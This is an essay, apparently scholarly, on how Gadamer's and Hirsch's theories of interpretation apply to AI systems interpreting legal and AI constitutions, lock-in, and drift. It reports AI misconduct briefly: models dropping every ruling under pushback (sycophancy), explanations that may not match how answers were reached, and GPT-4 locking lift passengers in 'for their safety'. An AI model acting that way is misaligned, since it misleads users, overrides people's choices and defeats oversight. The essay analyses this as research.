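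Gadamer held that a text's past reception shapes even readers who know nothing about it, an influence he called effective history. It is hard to see how a model could be an exception. In one respect, effective history shapes a model more completely than it shapes any person. An American who grew up with the Eighth Amendment was also shaped by having a body and a family, whereas a model has only what people recorded and what its trainers rewarded.

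But something can carry a tradition without belonging to it, as a library does. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) claims that every contemporary language model contains a "facsimile" of the world's philosophical literature, from every school and age. Nobody could belong to every school, because living by one can mean having reason to reject another. A Stoic thinks that virtue is the only real good, while an Epicurean thinks that pleasure is. A model that can argue equally well for either carries both traditions, but this ability gives no reason to think it belongs to either.

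Gadamer thought that traditions last because people affirm them and look after them, and that an inherited text makes a claim on its readers. An atheist who is an expert on Catholic Church law can tell a Catholic couple whether the church is likely to annul their marriage, perhaps better than their priest could. She applies the tradition skilfully, but it has no authority over her own marriage. A model is more like her than like a library, because it can also apply a tradition to new cases.

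Razeghi reserves "understanding" for people who stand in a history. He treats a model's output as a candidate reading, for which a person must take responsibility. That is a sensible policy for courts and schools, but it does not settle whether a candidate reading is correct. A system can read accurately without belonging to a tradition, as a speed camera does with number plates. Even if Pinell were right on all four points, a model might still be able to report what the drafters of the punishments clause meant.

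### Looking for a past meaning

Originalists have a special reason to be interested in this possibility, because if public meaning is a fact about how people used words in 1791, a model trained on more of their writing than any scholar has read seems well placed to find it. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, connect this hope with an ambition to take personal judgment out of judging, which they trace at least to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. Before chatbots, some originalists searched large collections of old texts for patterns of usage, but Coan and Surden argue that somebody still had to choose the collection and decide what the patterns meant.

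The old texts are also patchy. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) lists uneven digitisation, missing genres and a shortage of early sources among the obstacles to tracing how concepts have changed. With language models, researchers also often cannot find out which texts a company used for training. A model may well know what "domestic Violence" meant in 1787, since historians have explained it many times. A phrase whose meaning has shifted without anyone pointing it out would be a harder test.

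The same paper suggests that models could generate artificial texts to help researchers train and test their tools for periods with few sources. That may be useful, but a scholar who took such texts as evidence of how people once wrote would repeat the mistake of those who trusted the forged Donation of Constantine.

Models also give different readings on different occasions. Dörpinghaus and Tiemann, in *Do LLMs dream of antique hermeneutics?*, asked four models to apply methods of interpretation to religious, philosophical, poetic and conversational texts. The results varied considerably, and the researchers could not reproduce them. Human critics disagree with each other too, as Pettersson and Hall did over Wordsworth, but presumably neither would have changed his reading without a reason.

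On Hirsch's theory, this variation need not matter at first. He thought there could be no method for making good guesses about a text, so a model that offers three readings of a poem has usefully supplied three guesses. Someone must then test them against the evidence. A model could do this only if it kept a well-supported reading when someone objected and gave up a badly supported one.

### Two Supreme Court cases

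Coan and Surden ran a small trial of this kind with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They told each model that it was a Supreme Court justice and asked for a three-page opinion on whether all bans on elective abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb are unconstitutional, and on whether the Court should overrule a 2003 decision that let universities consider race in admissions. The models had to apply the law as it stood on 1 June 2022, a few weeks before the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

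Coan and Surden asked the questions in four ways. In one they left the method open, and in another they asked for the "living constitution" approach of Justices Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. In a third they told the model only that it was committed to original public meaning. In the last they described originalism at length and stressed that the original meaning is often unclear. Both models gave the same answers throughout.

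| Instruction to the model | Are all such abortion bans unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule the 2003 decision? |
|---|---|---|
| No method named | Yes | No |
| Living constitution | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | Reported inconsistently |

The last entry is uncertain because Coan and Surden's table lists both models as voting to overrule the 2003 decision, but their text describes both as keeping it.

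Under the long description, an original meaning counted as clear only if at least 75 percent of the public at the time would have recognised it. Otherwise, the judge could turn to precedent and moral reasoning. Both models decided that the original meaning was unclear on abortion and followed precedent. But nobody polled Americans in 1868, when the Fourteenth Amendment became law, so the models could not have known how many people shared any reading. They may just have been responding to the prompt's emphasis on unclear meanings.

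When Coan and Surden named no method, the models also followed precedent. The two scholars had expected this, since a system that works by prediction tends to stick to what is established. Their wording probably encouraged it too, because they asked for an opinion based on the existing law.

Coan and Surden report a fairly strong consensus among scholars that the original public meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment permits affirmative action. Yet both models, after the short instruction to follow that meaning, concluded that the Constitution forbids it. Coan and Surden suggest that the models learned from their training data to associate originalism with political conservatism. If so, they gave the conclusion that today's originalists tend to reach rather than the one supported by what the words meant in 1868. Gadamer would recognise this as the influence of a text's reception on a reader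 unaware of it. Hirsch could add that it is a mistake only because the amendment had a meaning in 1868 that the models could get wrong. But the scholars might be wrong instead, and two answers are very little evidence.

Asked why it gave an answer, a model will nearly always offer a plausible reason, but Coan and Surden warn that the reason may not describe how the model reached the answer. Gadamer wanted readers to be aware of how history had formed them, and a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a model has this awareness. People also misreport their own reasons, so models may differ from them only in degree.

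Coan and Surden then argued against each answer. When ChatGPT, ruling as a living constitutionalist, found the abortion bans unconstitutional, they replied that the Constitution never mentions abortion and that abortion was widely illegal when the Fourteenth Amendment was adopted, and made several other standard points. Both models reversed themselves in all eight cases.

Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear "sycophancy". It makes it difficult to follow Gadamer's advice that readers put their prejudices at risk, because a reader who abandons every view at the first objection risks little. It is equally bad for Hirsch's process of validation, because the favoured reading would depend on who spoke last.

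The trial was too small to establish how common this is. Coan and Surden call it an illustration and say a stronger study would have included both sides' briefs and hundreds or thousands of runs. They also told the model to "rewrite your decision", which it could have taken as a request for a different one. They used only respectable arguments against each answer, and no silly ones, so they couldn't tell whether the quality of an argument made any difference. Much more capable models have since replaced both models they tested.

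Coan and Surden's main conclusion depends less on the particular models. They propose a "law of conservation of judgment", meaning that handing a case to a machine moves the difficult choices elsewhere without removing them. If the person who writes the prompt does not choose a method, the model will in effect choose one. For example, the Third Amendment bars the government from quartering soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. Coan and Surden asked two models whether the governor of Colorado could stay in someone's house uninvited. One model applied the literal meaning of "soldier", the other did not, and they reached opposite conclusions. A user who saw only one of these answers might not have realised there was a choice between following the amendment's words and following its purpose.

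### Five models and fifty-six rules

Models also interpret rules written for AI systems. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers and to judge which of two answers is better. The developers then train a model on the results. The judging model therefore has to interpret the principles.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of how this can go wrong. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. Earlier passengers had mentioned a deadly virus and an order for everyone to stay where they were. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety. It released them only after the researchers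 said some time had passed.

To measure how far models disagree, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude. They asked five openly available models whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. That share was above 85 percent for two rules, one about recognising a right to equality and one that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

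Part of this disagreement may come from how He and colleagues adapted the rules, which Anthropic had written for choosing between two replies. One rule, for example, was to pick the reply that did more for freedom, equality and "a sense of brotherhood". The researchers turned that into a requirement that every reply support and encourage those things. It is easy to say which of two replies supports brotherhood more, but much harder to say whether a single reply, such as a soup recipe, supports it enough. An intentionalist would say that the models were tested on something Anthropic had not meant.

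The researchers then tried two remedies, both based on legal practice. The first was to tell the models how to read the rules. Using 5,000 conversations, they tested twelve strategies, such as reading a rule narrowly or reading it broadly in light of its purpose, on the five rules that had divided the panel most. For all five rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no instructions on how to read. Many of the strategies reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did on others. Without instructions, all five models tended to read broadly, though most read a few of the rules narrowly.

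The other remedy was to reword the rules. To test it, He and colleagues had one model apply each rule under all twelve strategies, standing in for twelve readers. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when the readers all agree and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. One rule originally required a reply to "discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment", and its average entropy was 0.265. When the rule was reworded to say that a reply must not promote or condone these things, the average fell to 0.027. Rewording a rule about minimising threats to humanity lowered its average from 0.413 to 0.033.

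Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But the soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so read literally, it breaks the old rule, while it plainly obeys the new one. The new rule may produce more agreement because it requires less. He and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to denounce something differs from a duty not to approve of it, and that more consistent judgments do not necessarily match what the rulemaker intended. Hirsch would have insisted on the second point, since a whole class can agree on a misreading, as his students did with Donne.

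### Whether models ought to agree

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object to the aim of making models agree. In their terms, "ambiguity collapse" occurs when a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the ways people would normally argue about it. They think the disagreement over humanity's benefit reflects a real variety of reasonable moral views. They say it might have been worse if all five models had agreed, because that would have created a false impression that only one reading was correct.

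Gur-Arieh and colleagues take their legal example from a 2024 insurance dispute about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta asked ChatGPT, which answered that it could. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, warn lawyers not to rely on chatbots for such answers, and Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Better models might overcome objections about reliability, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that the question assumes there is one correct answer. A judge would normally compare the possible definitions and defend a choice between them in public, where others could challenge it.

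The researchers are right that a judge should give reasons, but they infer too much from the models' disagreement. A letter is not ambiguous just because five people misread it in five ways. Some of the models may have misapplied the rule about humanity's benefit, and the researchers' rewording may have confused others. Finding out whether a rule has several legitimate readings requires examining what its authors meant or what its words conveyed, which counting the models' votes cannot establish.

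Their distrust of agreement between models is better supported. The panel's five models came from only three companies, with two each from Alibaba and Google, and all five had probably learned from many of the same texts. Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its contents were true, and agreement among these models may provide about as little confirmation.

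Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a more promising use of disagreement, in a system for moderating online content. A model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case, and if the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who make the policy. Hirsch could approve of this because those people may know what they meant, and Gadamer could approve because a hard case may show them that they had not fully understood their own rule.

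### The interpretive clause in Claude's constitution

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), also by Razeghi, argues that governing an AI system by general principles requires interpretation at some stage, because the principles do not determine what to do in particular cases. Anthropic addressed this in the much longer constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Where the constitution needs interpreting, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document "the most coherent version of itself", judged by the text, Anthropic's explanations, its views about particular cases, and Claude's understanding of the company's broader intentions.

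The clause makes coherence the goal and treats the authors' intentions as part of the evidence. Hirsch, by contrast, wanted to know what the author meant and used coherence as one sign of it. The difference would matter if the authors had made a mistake. Suppose a hospital handbook tells nurses to answer all patients' questions fully, but later says that only doctors may discuss a diagnosis. A nurse could make the handbook coherent by treating diagnoses as an exception. But perhaps the authors meant to let nurses discuss diagnoses too and forgot to delete the later line. Under a clause like Anthropic's, evidence of that intention would count, but it is unclear how much weight it should have against the more coherent reading.

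In practice, the clause is closer to Hirsch than its emphasis on coherence suggests, because an intentionalist would want to use almost all the evidence it mentions. He and colleagues had complained that systems like the one built on the 2023 rules had no equivalent of legislative history, and Anthropic's explanations now partly fill that gap. The authors can also still say what they meant and change the text.

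Gadamer would probably have been more interested in the reader. Anthropic uses the constitution in training Claude, so the text has helped to form the system that interprets it. When a reading seems natural to Claude, this may be because Claude has learned what the authors meant, or because something went wrong in training and a mistaken reading now seems obviously right. Claude cannot tell which is true from its sense that a reading fits, so somebody would have to check its readings against evidence of the authors' meaning that did not come from Claude.

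## What would a permanent AI interpreter be faithful to on each view?

Anthropic can still correct Claude's reading of its constitution or rewrite the constitution, but nobody could do either for a permanent AI interpreter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that advanced AI would make it feasible to build institutions of this kind, which could pursue the same detailed values for millions of years.

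### How an institution could keep its values

In the fourteenth century BC the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop his people worshipping any god but Aten, and put up monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died the old religion gradually returned, and his successors demolished many of the monuments. Finnveden and colleagues mention him as a ruler who wanted lasting influence but could not enforce it. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could make such enforcement possible. AI systems don't have to age or die, so a future ruler would not need an heir who agreed with him.

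Their scheme starts with copying. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 percent chance of error at any given point, and errors in different copies are independent. A computer that keeps three copies and goes with the majority will get that point wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and one that keeps five copies will get it wrong about once in 100,000. Keeping the copies in different parts of the world protects them against fires and earthquakes.

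But later readers can have an exact copy of a text and still not know how to apply it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the people who wrote the Bible recorded too little for anyone to work out what they would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies raise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing minds as well as texts. These minds could be emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of particular people's brains, or AI systems that had spent a long time asking the founders about hard cases. When an unclear case arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. It could reset its systems often, so that what they learned on the job did not gradually change their values. Other AI systems would follow the central interpreter's rulings and ask for guidance when unsure.

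Finnveden and colleagues regard their arguments about storage and defence as solid. They are less sure that anyone could give an AI system the right values and keep those values in place, though they know of no credible objection to total stability. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could simply stop changing. They mainly address what is feasible, and discuss only briefly whether people would or should do it.

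An interpreter that has to learn is harder to keep stable. It could not rule on execution by nitrogen without finding out what the gas does to people, and Finnveden and colleagues ask how to tell drift from a proper response to such new information. They say the answer depends on the institution's goal, but they suggest three warning signs. The interpreter may contradict something that its original version stated clearly. A less informed copy, given a faithful summary of a ruling, may conclude that the ruling breaks a rule that should never be broken. The ruling may also depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the interpreter heard the arguments. The institution could refuse to consider an argument that keeps causing trouble or, at the extreme, halt philosophy and technology altogether.

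The check by a less informed copy needs care. Someone from 1791 who heard only that a surgeon had cut out a patient's heart would probably think it was murder, not knowing that the patient got a new one. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that summaries can easily make good decisions sound terrible. A larger gap, which they do not discuss, is that all three signs compare the interpreter with itself, so an interpreter that misread the founding text on its first day and has read it the same way ever since would pass. Questioning the founders carefully at the start would reduce this risk, but only if they were still alive.

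### Whether a predictable judge is a faithful one

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagines a new country in 2030 whose legislators write the laws and whose only judge is a language model called Judge.AI. A citizen can describe what he plans to do and ask whether it is legal, and the answer will match the machine's ruling if he goes ahead and ends up in court. The machine ignores precedent, and people check its work only for the most glaring errors. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to follow the words of a law, must regard this country as a utopia, because he thinks predictability is their only real aim. He does not claim that the arrangement would be good.

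Paar (2026) would reject the premise, seeing AI's lack of genuine language comprehension as its fundamental problem as a judge. Even if the machine works, Kieffaber's view raises another problem. He thinks that some legal words, such as "cruel", run out of meaning in hard cases, and he doesn't mind how Judge.AI decides those. It could flip a coin, provided that it announced the result in advance and never changed it. Judge.AI might therefore flip a coin in 2030 to decide whether whipping is cruel and keep to the result for a million years. The ruling would be perfectly predictable, but a machine can be predictable and still consistently give the wrong result.

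Judge.AI seems faithful mainly because Kieffaber stipulates that it interprets words with perfect accuracy. Its predictability only lets people find out in advance how it will rule. That is still useful, because people can plan around a predictable judge, and critics can find its mistakes more easily if it always gives the same answer to the same question.

Kieffaber's defence also depends on laws being open to amendment. He calls the ban on cruel and unusual punishment "terribly written", and wants judges to enforce such laws exactly as worded so that everyone can see their flaws and the legislature can fix them. If nobody can amend the text, people could still discover its flaws this way, but they could not fix them.

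### What fidelity and drift would mean

Neither Hirsch nor Gadamer discussed AI interpreters, so what their theories imply about one has to be inferred. For an intentionalist, the interpreter is faithful as long as its rulings match what the authors meant, including what they meant for cases they did not foresee. It drifts when its rulings move away from that meaning. A new ruling that corrects an old mistake is not drift, and an interpreter that never changes may have been wrong all along. On this view, the interpreter can drift without anyone noticing, because what the authors meant does not depend on anyone's ability to find it out.

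That is a great advantage in theory, but it becomes less useful as the evidence runs out. The Senate debated the punishments clause behind closed doors in 1789, and error correction cannot restore speeches that nobody wrote down. An intentionalist can say there is a fact about what each senator meant, but the interpreter may never discover it.

Fidelity to an author's intention is harder when the author never considered the question, because there may be no fact to discover. Suppose a man leaves his piano to "the daughter who plays", and by the time he dies both his daughters play. If he never considered this possibility, even a perfect record of his thoughts would not show which daughter should get the piano. A judge with final authority would still have to award it to someone, and the ruling would neither match his intention nor depart from it.

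On Gadamer's view, an interpreter is faithful if it stays bound by the text, tests its existing beliefs against the text, and is subject to the same law as everyone else. Its rulings may change a good deal as circumstances change. It drifts when the text no longer constrains its rulings, for instance when it finds there only what it already believed. Repeating an old ruling could also be drift, if the interpreter does so out of habit when new circumstances require a different one.

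Legal scholars have discussed whether a machine could be subject to the same law as the people it judges. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, and that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, contrasts this ideal with authoritarian systems that place officials above the citizens they judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that swapping roles is only a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways.

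The punishments clause complicates this debate because it restricts those who punish, so an AI system that passed sentences could be subject to it even though nobody could whip the system. But nobody could stop a permanent AI interpreter from breaking the clause. The Supreme Court's rulings are final too, but Congress can remove justices, and in 1913 Americans amended the Constitution to override an 1895 ruling against a federal income tax. On this reading, which none of these scholars offers, a permanent AI interpreter would fail Gadamer's condition because of its powers, not because it is a machine.

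Gadamer also has trouble telling development from drift. The church's Council of Vienne (1311–1312) declared that anyone who insisted usury was no sin should be punished as a heretic. Usury then meant charging interest on a loan, and Catholics now take out mortgages without thinking it wrong. Defenders of the change say that the church kept its principle against exploiting people in need and applied it to a new economy. Critics say that it gave up an inconvenient rule. Both can agree that Catholics stayed within their tradition and kept arguing about the old texts. An intentionalist would ask what the council meant to condemn. Gadamer can ask whether later interpreters were willing to let the old texts correct them, but interpreters who are willing can still be wrong.

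### Four ways to build the interpreter

The simplest way to prevent drift might be to freeze the model, leaving its internal settings unchanged after training. A model frozen in 1791 would give the same answer now as it gave then about whether Congress may order whipping, but the people using it would have changed. If a prisoner today wrote that the food was terrific, the model might take this as a complaint, because in 1791 the word meant "causing terror". It could therefore misunderstand the case even if it read the clause correctly.

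An intentionalist could accept a frozen model that had understood the founders, as long as someone explained new facts to it in terms it knew. The model's builders would have to preserve a way of reading the rules as well as their words, because He and colleagues found that how a model reads a rule can change its verdicts.

Gadamer would probably be more worried. A frozen model might revise its first impression of the text during a case, but it would begin the next case with the same prejudices, so no encounter with the text could change them permanently. The resets that Finnveden and colleagues propose would have this effect by design.

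Regular retraining on current language would solve the problem with "terrific" but could make the interpreter misread old texts. Kieffaber notes that language models learn from an enormous amount of ordinary writing, and asks what ordinary public meaning could be if not that. The question is reasonable for a law passed last week, but a model trained on current writing would give an old text its present public meaning instead of the one it had when it was written. Article IV of the Constitution guarantees every state "a Republican Form of Government", and a model that knew only current English might connect this with the Republican Party, which was founded in 1854. An intentionalist would call the resulting rulings drift even if every living reader agreed with them.

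Gadamer would also object to such a model, because he wants readers to distinguish the text's horizon from their own before the two merge. He and the intentionalist could both accept a model that learned new usage while retaining the old, as historians do. They would disagree about a word like "cruel". If people in 2300 considered any prison cell cruel, Gadamer would let their situation help determine what the clause means. An intentionalist would first ask whether the drafters meant to ban whatever is cruel or only what they themselves considered cruel.

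A busy interpreter might soon write more about its founding text than everyone else put together. If developers trained each new version on these writings, it would learn mostly from earlier versions' interpretations. Suppose each version allows punishments 1 percent harsher than the harshest its predecessor allowed, a difference that seems too small to matter. A 15-day limit on solitary confinement would grow to 30 days after 70 versions and to more than 43 years after 700.

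As with the cake recipe, an intentionalist would compare the latest limit with what the founders meant, not with the previous limit. The tests that Finnveden and colleagues recommend would probably catch the error too, since a fresh copy of the first version would give a limit far from 43 years.

Gadamer could object that the interpreter no longer hears from anyone else, though not merely that its rulings have moved far from where they began. A model that reads mainly its own opinions will rarely meet anything that provokes it to notice its prejudices. Habermas's worry about people who control what others inherit also applies, even if the interpreter intends no harm. Judge.AI would avoid this particular problem because it does not follow precedent.

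Finally, the interpreter might consult a detailed simulation of the founders. The Foundry Project has trained a language model to answer in the voice of James Madison, who introduced the punishments clause in Congress, but for civic education rather than judging. Its makers used 468,000 words of primary sources and 1.8 million words of biography to write a 5,000-word description of Madison's character. The model scored 8.97 out of 10 on the project's own 36-prompt test. But the makers also used their description as the marking scheme, so the score measures how closely the model resembles their idea of Madison.

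Even if the interpreter could simulate Madison perfectly, it would have to choose when in his life to simulate him. In 1791 he told Congress that it had no power to create a national bank, and in 1816, as president, he signed a law creating one. The historian Cornell (2021) writes that when Madison repudiated his earlier opposition, he embraced a theory "far closer to living constitutionalism than to originalism". An intentionalist would want the Madison of 1789, along with simulations of the other people who voted for the clause.

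Such simulations could make up for lost evidence, since the interpreter could ask the founders what they had meant. They would not help with questions on which the founders had formed no intention. If the real Madison never decided whether the ban on cruelty should prevail over his own beliefs about which punishments were cruel, the simulated Madison's answer would be a new decision, and the interpreter would be following that decision rather than finding out what the real Madison had enacted.

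Gadamer did not think authors had special authority over the meaning of their works, so he would not let the simulated founders settle a case. He might welcome them as partners in conversation because, unlike a text, they could object when a reader misunderstood them. But if they could announce new meanings whenever they liked and the interpreter had to accept them, they would resemble Gadamer's absolute ruler, and nobody would be interpreting the law.

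### Verdicts on whipping and nitrogen

The right rulings on the punishments clause depend on which standard the interpreter follows. The verdicts in the table are inferences from each view, since neither Hirsch nor Gadamer considered these punishments.

| What the interpreter follows | Whipping | Execution by nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| The results the drafters expected | Allowed, because the same Congress prescribed it | No verdict, because they had no expectations about it |
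| The principle they enacted, if it bans whatever really is cruel and unusual | Forbidden if whipping really is cruel and unusual | Forbidden if such a death really is cruel and unusual |
| Public meaning in 1791 | Probably allowed, because whipping was a familiar legal punishment | Depends on whether readers in 1791 would have applied the words to such a death |
| Gadamer's account | Probably forbidden today, though perhaps allowed in 1791 | Open until a judge weighs the text, its reception and present knowledge |

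An interpreter could ask what the drafters would have expected if they had known about execution by nitrogen, but the answer would be a guess rather than a report of what they thought. Public meaning could also agree with the enacted principle. If readers in 1791 took "cruel" to cover whatever really is cruel, including punishments they wrongly approved of, the clause's public meaning could forbid whipping.

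Justice Brennan took a view close to the enacted principle in 1985, when the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the electric chair. In a dissent that Kieffaber quotes, he repeated the Court's earlier statement that a principle "must be capable of wider application than the mischief which gave it birth". That supports applying the clause to new methods of execution, but it doesn't settle which of them are cruel.

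Suppose an interpreter started work in 1791 and allowed whipping for a thousand years. If the standard is what the drafters expected, it would be faithful throughout. If the standard is the enacted principle, and whipping really is cruel and unusual, it would be unfaithful from the first day. On Gadamer's account, it might be faithful at first and become unfaithful later, though nobody could name the date. Someone who examined only its rulings could not tell which description was right.

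### Fixing the meaning and leaving the applications open

A mixed position might keep the best of both views by holding to the meaning the text had when it was adopted and letting its applications vary with the circumstances. *Living constitutions* (2026), which discusses constitutions for AI systems, borrows this idea from Solum, who lets interpreters fill the gaps that the original text leaves. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's similar argument that judges may change how they read a constitution even though its underlying meaning has stayed the same.

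For example, a trust founded in 1850 to keep a village school warm might have bought coal, then oil, and now a heat pump. Its trustees would have done different things for the same purpose. If they decided "warm" meant "friendly" and spent the money on parties, they would have changed what the instruction meant.

The example suggests a test for drift, though none of these sources proposes it in this form. When an interpreter changes a ruling, people should ask why. A new fact, such as how long a person breathing nitrogen stays conscious, would be a good reason, and so would better evidence of what "unusual" conveyed in 1791. The interpreter has drifted if it has instead given the word a different sense without saying so.

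The mixed position also explains how to apply guidance faithfully in circumstances radically different from those it was designed for. *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* (2026), a blog post that argues against turning the US Constitution's broad language into historically fixed rules, reports a conversation in which Claude said that AI systems and constitutional interpreters both have to do this. On the mixed position, they do it by keeping the meaning and finding out what has changed around it.

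This works well for heating a school, but cruelty is harder. An interpreter might come to believe that pain matters more than it had thought, without learning any new facts about whipping or the language of 1791. If the drafters enacted a principle, the fixed meaning of "cruel" doesn't show whether the interpreter has corrected an old moral error or made a new one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that future AI systems may use their own conceptions of "the good" to resolve ambiguous cases, much as Dworkin's ideal judge does. A change in those conceptions could then alter many rulings without altering the meaning of any word.

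An interpreter bound to forbid whatever really is cruel needs to know what cruelty is, so it could not safely refuse to think about the question. If it avoided every argument that might change its mind, its opinions would stay stable, but it would be neglecting its job. Finnveden and colleagues note that institutions that inquire into philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way, perhaps because there are moral truths for them to find.

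The mixed position still improves on either view alone. It explains why a ruling on nitrogen can be new without departing from the text's meaning, and why "Republican" does not refer to a party. But it also needs something like Gadamer's advice, because an interpreter that has to judge what is cruel should expose its judgment to people and texts that might correct it. That openness doesn't guarantee the judgment will be right, so in cases like whipping much of the problem of drift remains, in how the meaning is applied rather than in the meaning itself.

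### Human courts for AI interpreters

Human judges could provide some of that correction. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes an Estonian project for an AI system that would decide claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) goes further and proposes that AI companies set up courts to settle how their models should interpret their constitutions.

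In their scheme, users could press a button to report a model they thought had broken its rules, and a model could report its own uncertainty. An AI system would sort the reports and pass on the few that raised new questions. A court of perhaps five to seven full-time employees would choose which to hear, invite written comments from the public and publish its reasons. The company would use the rulings to train its next model, and models might consult them while working.

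Darmon and Reed want to avoid the fate of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about what people may post. By their count, the board decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, while Meta made hundreds of billions of such decisions. The board sat outside the company, which could ignore its recommendations, and each ruling applied only to nearly identical posts. A court inside an AI company could have much more influence, because training can teach a model to apply the reasons for one ruling to many others.

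The public comments and published dissents would give a model the contradiction that Gadamer thinks interpreters need, which would be especially useful if the model otherwise learned mainly from its own rulings. An intentionalist would be less satisfied, because Darmon and Reed leave the judges to work out whether the drafters' intentions should count. Darmon and Reed expect disagreements on this point to be productive, but until the judges agree on a standard, nobody can say whether their rulings are drifting from it. The two also say that their courts would build "a living constitution", which a founder who wanted a fixed meaning would hope to prevent.

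Darmon and Reed designed their court for companies that can retrain their models and rewrite their rules. If the court could overrule a permanent AI interpreter, the interpreter would no longer have final authority. If the court could only advise, the interpreter could ignore it, as Meta could ignore the Oversight Board. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise when they say it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A human court could be one of these exceptions.

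Its members would not be a fixed standard either. After a few generations, they would all have grown up under the interpreter's rulings, and its mistakes might seem natural to them. To notice those mistakes, they would need access to the founding text and the records of its adoption from a source the interpreter did not control.
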